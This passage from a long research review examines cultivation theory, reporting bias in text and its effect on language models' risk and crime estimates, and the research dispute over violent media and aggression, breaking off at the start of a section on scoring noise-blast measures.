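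Gerbner and colleagues replied that the same data showed a link between viewing and fear in the high-crime areas of the city, and cited this as an example of resonance. The reply has some force, because living in a neighbourhood cannot explain why some of its residents are more afraid than others. But it is also a substantial concession, because it means television might have little effect on fear in safer places. Later work on news supports a more general link. In *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime*, Romer, Jamieson and Aday (2003) analysed national surveys and a survey of more than 2,300 Philadelphia residents, and found that people who watched more local television news were more afraid of crime, whatever the local crime rate.

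Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch raised a broader version of the objection in 1980. They reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner's team had used, and the cultivation effects vanished when they adjusted for several characteristics at once, such as income and education. Poorer and less educated people watch more television and also trust others less. Gerbner's team had mostly adjusted for one characteristic at a time, which can leave some of the influence of the others in the result.

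In the 1980 report, Gerbner and colleagues accepted that the overall link between television viewing and alienation seemed to disappear when several characteristics were controlled for at once. But among people with some college education, the correlation was 0.14 both before and after the controls, while among people who had not finished high school it was close to zero throughout. For the five-question index of violence and fear, controls reduced the overall correlation from 0.16 to 0.11, so the measured characteristics accounted for about a third of the original link. Unmeasured characteristics, such as poor health or living alone, might account for some of the rest.

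Measurement is another weakness. Potter (1994) reviewed the field's methods in *Cultivation Theory and Research* and found that researchers had always relied on people's own reports of their viewing. When Hawkins and Pingree compared viewing diaries with a simple scale from "never" to "often", the two measures agreed poorly for every type of program except cartoons. Definitions of heavy viewing also varied: someone who watched three hours a day would count as a medium viewer in one study, heavy in another and "excessive" in a third. Researchers could therefore choose, even without meaning to, the cut-off that gave the clearest result.

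In their defence, Gerbner and colleagues say that they need only a rough ranking of viewers, and that they follow up the group comparisons with analyses of the actual hours. Random errors in people's reports of their viewing, or in the measure of the outcome, would also make the correlation look smaller than it is. Answers to the five questions in the 1979 index were only weakly related (their internal consistency was 0.34, where 1 is perfect). If that was only random error, a true correlation of 0.17 would have shown up as about 0.10. Systematic errors are more worrying, because if anxious people remember or admit to more viewing, self-reports could produce a correlation where none exists.

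### Following viewers and programs over time

Fear might also lead to viewing. Frightened people may stay in at night with the television on, or watch crime stories to learn how to cope with danger. To separate the two directions, Gerbner's team followed 349 schoolchildren in New Jersey. Those who watched more television in one year had higher scores for fear and mistrust the next year, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores, IQ and family background. But fear and mistrust also predicted later viewing. Gerbner and colleagues argue, correctly, that influence in one direction doesn't rule out influence in the other. But when influence runs both ways, a correlation from a single survey probably overstates television's effect.

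Among the boys, heavy viewing was associated with rising fear in those who started with little and falling fear in those who started with a lot. This is the best direct evidence in the report for mainstreaming because it shows change in the same individuals, but it comes from only about 70 boys.

Jamieson and Romer avoided differences between viewers by comparing years. They had students count violent sequences in 475 hours of popular American dramas broadcast between 1972 and 2010. The rate fell from 6.5 an hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996, then rose to 3.7 by 2010. They compared the rate in each of 25 years with the share of Americans who told the polling company Gallup that they would be afraid to walk alone at night somewhere near home. Two long-term trends can look alike by chance, so they removed the trend from each series and examined only the yearly departures from it.

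In a year when television showed one more violent sequence per hour than the trend, the share of Americans who were afraid was about one percentage point higher (with a margin from 0.5 to 1.4). People's beliefs about whether crime in their area had gone up followed the FBI's crime figures, and violence on television did not predict them. Jamieson and Romer conclude that drama frightens people by drawing them into the story, without needing to change their beliefs about crime. This would support Gerbner's prediction about fear but contradict the usual explanation for it, that viewers first come to believe the world is dangerous.

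The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The yearly correlation between television violence and fear, unadjusted for crime rates and perceived crime, was 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with 25 data points. Gallup's question about crime was also a poor measure of first-order effects, because it asked whether there was more crime than a year ago. Television could make people overestimate the amount of crime every year without making them think it was rising. Jamieson and Romer say that only controlled experiments with long-term exposure to different amounts of violent television could clearly test for causation.

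## Distorted frequencies in text and what models learn from them

Cultivation research starts from a gap between how often things happen on television and how often they happen in life. Text has a similar gap, because people write about murders and plane crashes but hardly ever about an uneventful trip to work. Computer scientists call this reporting bias, and they were studying how it affects what machines learn years before anyone ran experiments on stories and chatbots.

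### Why unusual events fill the page

How much text an event gets depends on how often it happens and how often somebody writes about it. Let w be the share of all cases in which the event happens, and r the fraction of those cases that somebody reports. Its share of the reports, t, is then

t = (w × r) / (the sum of w × r over all kinds of case)

The denominator only makes the shares add up to 1, so an event's share in text is proportional to its share in the world times its rate of reporting.

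Suppose that 1 bus journey in 1,000 ends in an accident, and that people report half of the accidents and 0.5% of the other journeys. In 100,000 journeys, there would be 50 reports of accidents and about 500 of ordinary journeys. Accidents would therefore make up about 9% of the reports, roughly 90 times their real share. Collecting more text wouldn't correct this distortion. If people wrote ten times as much about every kind of journey, the share would still be 9%, because only the ratio between the two reporting rates matters.

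The formula can also be used to calculate reporting rates from coverage. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage, an eighth of their share of deaths. Homicide's share of coverage in the *New York Times* was 43 times its share of deaths, and the other two outlets were similar. Dividing the homicide ratio by the ratio for heart disease and cancer shows that a homicide received roughly 340 times as much coverage as a death from either disease.

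Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, warned that programs that collect general knowledge by counting statements would inherit such distortions. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They also compared American crash statistics for 2006 with the number of times the text mentioned each kind of crash. The last column below shows mentions per crash.

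| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the absolute numbers in that column mean little, but the differences between the rows are far too large for this mismatch to explain.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to ordinary communication, in which speakers leave out what listeners already know and dwell on what will interest them. The bias also varies by genre and is most extreme in fiction, because a novelist can invent any number of murders.

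### From text frequencies to a model's estimates

People overestimate memorable dangers too. *CogBias* (2026) cites research from 1982 in which people estimated the rates of homicides and plane crashes as much higher than they were. In a language model, reporting bias is the closest counterpart to first-order cultivation, the shift in a viewer's estimate of how common something is. The case for expecting such a shift is in one respect stronger for a model than for a viewer, because pretraining directly rewards the model for matching the frequencies in its text, even when they are distorted.

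The analogy weakens because a model can learn different frequencies for different kinds of text. Suppose that murder accounts for 1% of deaths in reference works and 50% in thrillers. A model that treats a question about causes of death as the start of a reference article should answer 1%. If it assigns a 10% chance to the text being a thriller instead, its average answer is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. Whether stories distort a model's estimates depends on how much the frequencies it learned from one genre affect its answers in another, not just on how many murders the training text contains.

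A model can also learn the published figures in its training text, along with articles on how the news misrepresents risk. Text also implies obvious facts that nobody states directly. Gordon and Van Durme point out, for example, that "both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs. So distortion should be worst where no statistic exists, or where a question doesn't prompt the model to use one.

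Three language models did worse in an early test than simple word counts from the web at matching estimates of real-life frequencies. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) estimated how often people do various things over a lifetime, from blinking to dying, and compared these estimates with the scores that the models gave to words in sentences such as "The person is ___". On a measure of mismatch where 0 is perfect, the word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77. The models did better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as eating, but exaggerated rare events even more.

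BERT overestimated how often people die, perhaps because Wikipedia has so many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated newsworthy events such as being murdered or arrested. This fits the idea that each model learns the biases of its own sources. Shwartz and Choi conclude that models amplify the bias in their training text, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because they counted words in a different collection of text from those the models were trained on.

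A deeper problem with the test is that it doesn't ask the model about the world. If sentences that begin "The person is" often end in "killed", a model that predicts "killed" is correctly predicting text. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the general point that the probability of a sentence matches the probability of an event only if the training text reports events at their true rates. A fair test has to ask the model about the world directly, which became practical once models could follow instructions.

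Larger models may handle the question better, but more data of the same kind should not change the underlying frequencies. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in models that learn from captioned pictures. People rarely mention where objects are in relation to one another, and usable examples made up only about 0.1% of one huge caption collection. Adding data, parameters or translated captions did not teach the tested models to handle these relations, but captions written by annotators with specific instructions did help. Because the result concerns missing information, it is only indirect evidence about exaggerated risks.

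### Models on a media diet

Two studies from 2023 varied the news that a model read.

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) further trained BERT on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. They turned survey questions, such as whether the outbreak was a "major" or "minor" threat, into sentences with a gap, and measured how much the extra training had raised or lowered the probability of each answer. These scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of the outlet's audience who gave that answer, compared with 0.27 for unmodified BERT.

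The overall correlation for consumer confidence was only 0.10, but it was 0.38 for questions about how the country's economy had recently done and -0.27 for questions about how respondents' own finances had changed. People know their own finances without the news, much as heavy viewers of male-dominated television still know roughly how many women there are. But that would explain a correlation of zero better than a negative one.

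The 0.46 correlation is two to four times the size of the usual media effect, but the two aren't comparable. Chu and colleagues correlated model scores with the answers of whole groups, which are far more predictable than those of individuals. People also choose outlets that suit them, and outlets write for their existing audiences. Chu and colleagues state that their studies do not measure causation. The correlation does show that a week of an outlet's text contains information about what its audience thinks.

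In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether partisan text changes a model's political leanings. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text, from either news sites or Reddit, and then scored each model's responses to 62 political statements on scales from -10 to 10. The models generally moved in the direction of the text's leaning, but mostly not by much. On social issues, RoBERTa shifted by an average of 0.64 points after training on news and 1.60 after training on Reddit. The exception was left-wing Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa six points, from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

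Feng and colleagues then trained four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false claims. The version previously trained on right-wing Reddit scored 88.0 on hate speech against Black people and 86.9 on hate speech against white people, while the left-wing Reddit version scored 89.8 and 85.1. These differences are under two points, but they matter more than the political questionnaire results because they show that the partisan text also affected a task that didn't involve giving political opinions.

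The finding that partisan text shifts opinions seems to hold for newer models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a study from the same year in which continued pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state made models more favourable to the Chinese government. But a shift in opinion is different from a distorted sense of how often things happen. A newspaper that praises a government is arguing for a view, while cultivation is supposed to work through stories that don't argue for one.

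### Crime and risk estimates from newer models

Nguyen and Lin (2026) ran a test much closer to Gerbner's subject in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*. They asked seven models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Gallup has long asked people nearly the same question.

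In Chicago, all seven models rated neighbourhoods with more recorded violence as less safe, with correlations from -0.38 to -0.80. In Los Angeles, six of the seven did. A model that had learned from crime stories only that places are generally dangerous could not rank neighbourhoods this way.

However, all seven models also rated Los Angeles neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents as less safe, even after Nguyen and Lin adjusted for violent crime and income. At equal crime and income, GPT-4o-mini rated a neighbourhood that was 78% Hispanic 1.14 points less safe than one that was 11% Hispanic. For DeepSeek V4, the difference was 1.35 points. In Chicago, the share of Black residents and the crime rate are too closely correlated for the data to separate their effects. Recorded crime partly reflects where police patrol, but in a further check, the models' safety ratings tracked homicides,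 which are nearly always recorded, more closely than offences whose recording depends on patrols.

GPT-4o-mini still penalised Hispanic areas in Los Angeles when Nguyen and Lin put a neighbourhood's actual crime ranking into the prompt. By contrast, viewers in Shrum's research corrected their estimates after just a reminder of where their examples came from. The interventions differ, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that published statistics will simply override what a model has learned elsewhere.

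It is unclear where the models learned this bias. Nguyen and Lin counted how often each neighbourhood's name occurs in Dolma, the open training dataset, and adjusting for these counts did not reduce the effect. How common or rare a name is in text therefore does not explain the bias by itself. What the text says about those neighbourhoods may well be responsible, but the study did not separate news, police reports, forum gossip and crime novels, so the bias could come entirely from non-fiction.

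Other risk estimates are harder to interpret because there is no true frequency to compare them with. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that models' answers average 10.2%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts' estimates vary more widely. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the main cause. They could have learned this answer from films about rebellious machines or from the writing of AI researchers who worry about the same danger.

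### Is there a "mean world" model?

Gerbner's best-known claim was about mistrust, a second-order effect. The nearest equivalent for models is *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), which surveyed eight models on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The "safe" items cover danger and also whether life is cooperative or cut-throat, which is close to what the mean world index measures. On average, the models rated the world as less safe than a sample of 5,171 people did, and also as less good, enticing and alive. Claude Opus 5's safety rating was close to the human average.

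The base version of Llama 3.1 70B answered within the human range on safety, but the post-trained version fell below it. This gloom resembles Gerbner's mean world, but if violent stories in pretraining had caused it, the base model should have been gloomy too. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches a model to look for harm in requests, may also teach it that the world is harmful.

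The comparison deserves only moderate weight. It rests on one pair of models, and a base model given a questionnaire will probably continue it the way a human respondent would, whatever else it has learned, which would almost guarantee answers in the human range.

Dohmen's master's thesis *Digital Blue* (2025) applies cultivation theory to chatbots. In it, GPT-4 and Gemini were more critical than survey respondents about trust in the police and police authority. Dohmen did not examine the training text. If the critical tone comes from that text, news is a more likely source than fiction, because the research Dohmen reviews finds that crime dramas portray the police favorably while news coverage focuses on misconduct.

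No study seems to have measured a mean world bias in a model and traced it to narrative text, but the experiment is feasible. Roland and So already trained two small models that differed only in whether novels made up a quarter of their training text. A follow-up experiment would keep the amount of fiction fixed and vary what happens in it.

Researchers could set the stories in an invented country, so that no model has other information about it. They would train one group of models on stories in which 5% of the characters suffer violence, a second on stories in which 50% do, and a third on news reports of the violent events. Half the models in each group would also get the same official crime statistics for the country. Each condition would need several training runs, and every model would need the same post-training.

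The researchers would then ask each model to continue a story, estimate the country's crime rate, answer the mean world questions about its inhabitants, and advise a traveller on whether to accept a lift there. Cultivation theory predicts that the more violent stories will raise the crime estimate even in models that have read the statistics. If only the story continuations change, the models are distinguishing between genres. If the estimates rise only where the statistics are missing, the models are using stories to fill gaps in their knowledge, as viewers with little direct experience seem to do. Running the same questions before and after post-training would also show whether the gloom in Llama's answers comes from the stories or from the safety training.

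## Violent media and aggression: the proposed mechanisms and the main evidence

Cultivation theory is about what viewers believe. A separate and much more heated debate is about whether violent films and games make people act more aggressively. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines aggression as behaviour directed at another person with the immediate intent to cause harm, by someone who believes that it will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. By this definition, a child who pushes another off a tricycle is aggressive, but a dentist who hurts a patient during treatment is not. Violence is aggression that aims at extreme harm, such as death. Most studies in this field measure milder aggression, while the public debate is mostly about violence.

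### The General Aggression Model

The psychologists Anderson and Bushman combined five older theories into the General Aggression Model. Its basic unit is the episode, a single round of a social encounter. For example, a man watches a brutal fight in a film, walks out into a packed lobby, and somebody bumps into him.

The short-term part of the theory covers these few minutes. The man's temperament, beliefs and habits combine with the situation (the film, the crowd, the bump) to produce an internal state of thoughts, feelings and arousal.

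A violent film affects a viewer's thoughts by priming. Ideas that often occur together become linked in memory, so activating one also activates the others. Seeing a gun on screen makes "shoot" and "hurt" come to mind more easily for a while. In a 1967 experiment by Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage, angry participants behaved more aggressively in a room with guns than in one with badminton rackets. Several experiments have found that violent clips can also provoke hostile feelings directly.

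Arousal, such as a racing heart, can strengthen whatever a person is already inclined to do. It also fades slowly, so the man may still be tense from the film when he feels the bump, and he may mistake that tension for anger at the stranger. If he decides he is angry, he may stay ready to hit back even after his pulse returns to normal.

The next stage is appraisal. The man interprets the bump immediately and without effort. If his head is full of aggressive thoughts, he will probably take it as an attack, but if he has been thinking about how crowded the lobby is, he will take it as an accident. He reconsiders only if he has the time and mental capacity, and if his first interpretation is both important and unsatisfying. Otherwise he acts on impulse. Either way, his action affects how the stranger responds, which starts the next episode.

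To explain the long-term effects of watching thousands of such scenes, Anderson and Bushman draw on the psychologist Rowell Huesmann's idea that children learn scripts, which are well-rehearsed sequences of events that they use to judge how a situation usually goes and what to do in it. Each repetition strengthens the links within a script and adds new ways to recall it. A child who has seen people use guns to settle several thousand disputes on television should therefore recall that script easily, even in situations unlike the original ones. Repeated exposure is also thought to teach viewers that aggression works, make them expect hostility from others, and desensitise them, so that violence upsets them less.

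Anderson and Bushman argue that personality is the sum of these learned structures and that heavy exposure therefore changes a person's dispositions. Other people may then reinforce the change, as when teachers and well-behaved classmates start to avoid an aggressive child, leaving the child with peers who are more aggressive.

Evidence for the short-term part of the theory doesn't automatically support the long-term part. An idea that comes to mind easily for ten minutes may leave no trace the following week, and Funder and Ozer warn that effects can level off with repetition. A desensitised viewer, who no longer reacts strongly to violence, should leave the cinema less aroused but with more scripts for aggression ready. The theory allows for both effects, so it does not clearly predict whether one more film affects a habitual viewer more than a newcomer.

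Anderson and Bushman's account also allows for media effects to be small. They call provocation by another person perhaps the most important single cause of aggression. In their account, the film mainly affects how the man interprets being bumped, and if nobody bumps into him, he may not become aggressive at all.

### Two rival accounts

Ferguson, Rueda and colleagues (2008), in *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, propose a "catalyst model" in which a genetic predisposition, stronger in males, produces an aggressive temperament in childhood and an aggressive personality in adulthood. Family violence also contributes. People with this personality become violent under strain, such as a divorce or legal trouble, and the more prone to violence they are, the less strain it takes.

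In this account, media violence is only a "stylistic catalyst". Someone who has already decided to attack may copy a method from a game, but without the game the attack would still happen in another form. Any correlation between playing violent games and aggression would then come from aggressive people seeking them out.

Ferguson and colleagues criticise the General Aggression Model for treating people as blank slates who passively absorb what they see. This is partly unfair, because Anderson and Bushman include genetic predispositions among the things a person brings to an episode and say that biological factors work through learning, arousal and emotion. But they say little in their review about how much of the variation in aggression these factors explain. If they explain most of it, the media are a minor influence.

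Surveys of students give the catalyst model some support. In one survey by Ferguson and colleagues, an aggressive temperament, family violence and being male predicted violent crime, while exposure to violent games did not. *Personality, Parental, and Media Influences*, a survey of 355 undergraduates, concludes that preventing child abuse and domestic violence would reduce violence more cheaply than efforts aimed at media content.

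But surveys like these can't settle the matter. If years of violent games make a person's temperament more aggressive, as Anderson and Bushman believe, then comparing only people with equal temperaments removes part of the effect researchers are looking for. Adjusting for family violence is much safer, since a teenager's games are unlikely to have caused it.

According to the oldest account, catharsis, watching or acting out violence in a story releases aggressive feelings and leaves people calmer. The General Aggression Model predicts the opposite. The idea of catharsis goes back to Aristotle's theory of tragedy, and Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud later used a version of it to treat hysteria. It was a leading theory among psychologists until about 1960, when laboratory experiments, including Albert Bandura's on imitation, began to show the reverse.

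Many players still believe that violent games relieve aggression. Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, suggest that these players mistake a better mood for a drop in aggression. In two studies, regular players filled out short questionnaires before and after each gaming session for two weeks. Players were in a better mood after playing, and those whose mood was better believed more strongly in catharsis, regardless of how aggressive they felt. In the first study, aggressive feelings tended to be higher after violent games. In the second, they were unrelated to how violent the game was. Neither result fits catharsis, but the studies provide little evidence about cause because the players chose their own games.

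Experiments with random assignment distinguish the three accounts more clearly. If half of a group plays a violent game and the other half a peaceful one, the General Aggression Model predicts more aggression from those who played the violent game, the catharsis claim predicts less, and the catalyst model predicts the same amount, though perhaps in a different style.

### How researchers measure aggression

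The most common laboratory substitute for real violence is the competitive reaction time task. The researcher tells a participant that they are racing an opponent in another room to press a button. Before each round, the participant sets the volume and length of a noise blast that the opponent will hear after losing. There is no opponent, and a computer program determines who wins and how much noise the participant gets in return. Researchers count louder and longer blasts as more aggression.

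In the hot sauce task, the participant learns that another person dislikes spicy food, then decides how much hot sauce that person will have to eat. The researcher then weighs the sauce. The task fits Anderson and Bushman's definition rather well, because the participant knows that the other person wants to avoid the sauce. The noise task is more ambiguous, since a player might choose a loud blast to distract a rival and win the next round. In both tasks, the participant knows that a researcher has approved the harm, which is rarely true in a fight.

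Another weakness of the noise task is that researchers can score it in different ways. They can use the average volume, the length, both together, or only the blasts above some cut-off, such as 8 on a 10-point scale. Ferguson and colleagues list five studies of violent games that all scored it differently. One of them, by Anderson and Karen Dill, had four measures (volume and length, after wins and after losses), and only length after losses showed a significant effect. With four independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

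Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly measure aggression by asking people about it. Anderson's lecture slides list measures such as fights at school, robbery, verbal aggression and ratings by teachers, peers and parents. Greitemeyer (2019), in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, used a typical self-report scale. American adults rated how often they had done each of ten things in the past six months, such as pushing another person or spreading gossip about people they disliked, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often").

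These measures are closer to everyday life, but people may hide what they have done, and parents see little of what happens at school. Serious aggression is also rare. The average score in Greitemeyer's first survey was 1.38, so most answers were at or near "never". Among the 980 people who answered again six months later, violent gaming did not reliably predict their own later aggression, but their friends' gaming predicted it slightly (a standardised coefficient of 0.09). Participants reported their friends' gaming and aggression themselves, so the result may partly reflect how they see other people.

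### The case for an effect

Supporters of the General Aggression Model rely mainly on meta-analyses. A large one by Anderson and colleagues, *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), covers eastern and western countries and applied stricter quality standards than earlier reviews. In the studies that met those standards, the average correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour was 0.21 in experiments, 0.26 in cross-sectional surveys (which question people once) and 0.20 in longitudinal studies.

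The argument from these numbers is that each design makes up for what the others lack. Three designs with different flaws would be unlikely to agree if violent media had no effect on aggression.

This is a reasonable argument, but the three numbers measure different things. Most experiments measure aggression minutes after play, and Kühn, Kugler and colleagues think these short-term effects are mostly priming (*Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, 2018). The longitudinal figure of 0.20 is a raw correlation between earlier gaming and later aggression, so it doesn't account for how aggressive players already were at the start.

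*Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014), a meta-analysis of 98 studies with 36,965 participants, found that violent games increase aggression and reduce helpful behaviour, while games about helping others do the opposite. This difference supports a role for content, which should matter less if the effect came only from excitement or from sitting at a screen.

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) provides a better test of the long-term claim. It included only studies that measured physical aggression twice and adjusted for its initial level. The 24 studies had more than 17,000 participants in total, with average ages from 9 to 19, and their two measurements were three months to four years apart. The combined coefficient linking violent game play to later physical aggression was 0.11 (uncertainty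 range 0.10 to 0.13), or about 0.08 after also adjusting for the other background characteristics available in each study.

A coefficient of 0.11 means that, of two children who start out equally aggressive, the one whose violent gaming is one standard deviation higher will on average end up 0.11 standard deviations more aggressive. That would move a child from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, or to about the 53rd if the coefficient were 0.08. Both coefficients are about half the raw longitudinal correlation from 2010, and most of the difference probably comes from adjusting for how aggressive the children already were.

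Prescott and colleagues found that the effect also varied by ethnicity, being largest among white participants, smaller among Asian participants and not significant among Hispanic participants. However, the difference between groups was statistically significant only when they assumed that all studies of the same group estimate one true effect. It was not significant when they let the true effect vary from study to study, which is more realistic for samples from several countries. A theory of human memory would not obviously predict such differences, but the evidence for them is weak.

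These estimates don't settle whether an effect of 0.08 or 0.11 is large enough to matter. Anderson's slides compare the effects of violent games with medical ones, such as the effect of aspirin on heart attacks. This comparison makes the effect of games seem more important than it is, because few people in an aspirin trial have a heart attack, and a correlation with a rare outcome stays small even when a drug prevents a large share of the cases. Critics also doubt that the true effect of violent games is this large, and some reanalyses put it close to zero.

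### Violent films and violent crime

If violent films make people more aggressive for a few hours, assaults might rise on nights when millions watch one. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) tested this in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, using American box-office and police data from 1995 to 2004. They used a published violence score to divide films into strongly violent (*Hannibal*), mildly violent (*Spider-Man*) and non-violent (*Runaway Bride*). The weekend audience for strongly violent films ranged from almost nobody to 12 million, depending on what the studios happened to release.

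Rain could send people to the cinema and also keep them off the streets, so Dahl and DellaVigna adjusted for weather, season and holidays. They also replaced each weekend's actual audience with a prediction based on the following weekend's. Attendance falls at a steady rate after a film opens, so the prediction reflects the film's popularity but not that day's weather. The table shows the change in the number of assaults for every million people in the audience.

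| Type of film | 6 p.m. to midnight | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly violent | −1.3% | −1.9% |
| Mildly violent | −1.1% | −2.1% |
| Non-violent | No significant change | No significant change |

Dahl and DellaVigna found that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. Assaults did not increase on the following Monday and Tuesday or over the next three weeks, so the films had not simply delayed them.

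Assaults drop during the evening because people sitting in a cinema aren't out in places where they might get into fights. Violent films have the larger effect because they attract young men, who commit more assaults. The drop after midnight is more surprising, because by then the audience has left with the violence fresh in mind. Dahl and DellaVigna think it happened largely because people who spent the evening at a film drank less, since American cinemas at the time didn't serve alcohol. In line with this, the drop was larger for assaults that involved alcohol or drugs, and for offenders just over the legal drinking age than for those just under it.

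At first sight this looks like evidence for catharsis, but Dahl and DellaVigna explain it with a formula for β, the change in violent crime for each addition to a film's audience:

β = x(α_y − σ_y) + (1 − x)(α_o − σ_o)

Here x is the share of the audience that belongs to the "young" group (y), which has a strong taste for violent films. The "old" group (o) is everyone else. For each group, α is the amount of violence that follows from seeing the film, and σ is the amount that would have followed from what the group would have done instead.

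A film can make its viewers more violent and still reduce crime, as an invented example shows. Suppose that older people never assault anyone, so only the first half of the formula counts. A million young people add 3% to the night's assaults if they go out drinking, 1% if they watch a violent film and 0.5% if they watch a romantic comedy. A laboratory experiment would therefore find the violent film twice as harmful as the comedy. If 80% of the violent film's audience is young, a million viewers change crime by 0.8 × (1 − 3) = −1.6%. If only 30% of the comedy's audience is young, a million viewers change crime by 0.3 × (0.5 − 3) = −0.75%. The violent film prevents more assaults because it draws more young people who would otherwise have gone drinking.

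Dahl and DellaVigna also used data on film audiences to estimate how much of the result came from self-selection. After allowing for it, they estimated that violent films led to more crime than non-violent ones, as the laboratory experiments would suggest, but that this effect was smaller than the reduction in crime from keeping people away from riskier activities. The estimate depends on assumptions about who goes to which film. It also covers only one night and the few weeks after it, so it does not test the claim that years of violent stories build aggressive habits.

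This kind of displacement does not happen in a language model. People have limited time, so an evening at the cinema keeps them away from the bar. Training on a violent story does not keep a model from doing something more harmful in the meantime, nor does it reduce the model's opportunities to do harm once people start using it. One text can replace another in the training data, as when Roland and So replaced a quarter of BERT's encyclopedia text with novels. But σ then stands for the effect of the text that was left out, so the comparison is between two kinds of content, as it is between the violent film and the comedy. Self-selection is also absent, because the developers choose the text. The fall in crime on film nights is therefore no reason to expect violent stories to make a model behave better.

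## The replication dispute over violent video games

In 2010, Anderson and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.21 between violent games and aggressive behaviour in experiments. Huesmann described the result as "nailing the coffin shut" on doubts about the link, but other psychologists continued to doubt it. They first argued that null results had gone unpublished, and later questioned how researchers score aggression and whether the remaining effect is large enough to matter. Supporters have answered most of these objections, some of them well.

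### Estimating what journals left out

Hilgard (2016) argued in *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* that the laboratory effect was smaller than Anderson and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis suggested. In 2017, Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder published a full reanalysis of the 2010 data. They found a good deal of publication bias among the experiments, although Anderson and colleagues had reported little.

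Publication bias can make small experiments appear to show larger effects than large ones. Results from small experiments vary widely around the true effect, while results from large ones fall close to it, so a graph of effect against precision should look like a symmetrical funnel. If small experiments with null results go unpublished, one side of the funnel is missing and the average of the published results is too high. In the experiments on violent games, effects were smaller in larger samples. An unusual number of p-values (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) also fell between 0.01 and 0.05, just low enough to count as significant.

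The simplest correction, trim and fill, estimates how many points are missing from the thin side of the funnel, adds mirror images of the points opposite, and recalculates the average. Here it gave 0.18. Regression methods usually correct more. They fit a line through the results, using each study's standard error (SE), a measure of its random noise:

r = b₀ + b₁ × SE

The intercept, b₀, is the effect that the line predicts for an infinitely large study, which would have no random noise. Suppose the average r is 0.30 in experiments with about 50 people (a standard error of 0.15) and 0.14 in experiments with about 400 people (a standard error of 0.05). The slope is then 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6, and the intercept is 0.14 − 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.06, well below either group's average.

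A third method, p-curve, examines how only the significant p-values are distributed. If an effect is real, many more of them fall below 0.01 than just below 0.05, while without any effect they are spread evenly. For the experiments that Anderson and colleagues had rated best, the curve was roughly flat, and the method estimated a correlation of 0.08. Hilgard's team concluded that the true effect was at most 0.15 and possibly as small as 0.02.

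They also suggested why the best-rated experiments had shown larger effects. The quality filter had removed nearly all the non-significant results, so the experiments that remained may have been the most biased selection. Four out of five of these experiments also had fewer than the roughly 140 participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21. If the true correlation is 0.08, 140 participants give only about a 24% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require 960.

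Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied in the same journal with *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. They accepted that selective publishing had distorted the evidence but thought the distortion was modest. They removed outliers, applied another version of trim and fill, averaged only the five most precise studies, and used a model with an assumed probability that journals would publish a null result. Many of the adjusted estimates stayed close to the original.

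Hilgard responded that trim and fill is known to correct too little, and that averaging a few precise studies removes only part of the bias. The publication model might also overestimate the effect if researchers had tried several analyses until one was significant, though Hilgard called this a guess. The regression method can correct too much, because small experiments sometimes find larger effects for good reasons, such as closer supervision of the participants. No statistical adjustment can recover what the unpublished studies found. The exchange established that there is some publication bias but left the size of the laboratory effect uncertain. Hilgard's team did not dispute the correlations from surveys and longitudinal studies.

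### Scoring the noise blasts

Even if journals published every experiment, researchers could still inflate the effect by choosing among several ways to score aggression. In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) found at least 13 published ways to score aggression from the noise-blast task and applied them to three of their own experiments.

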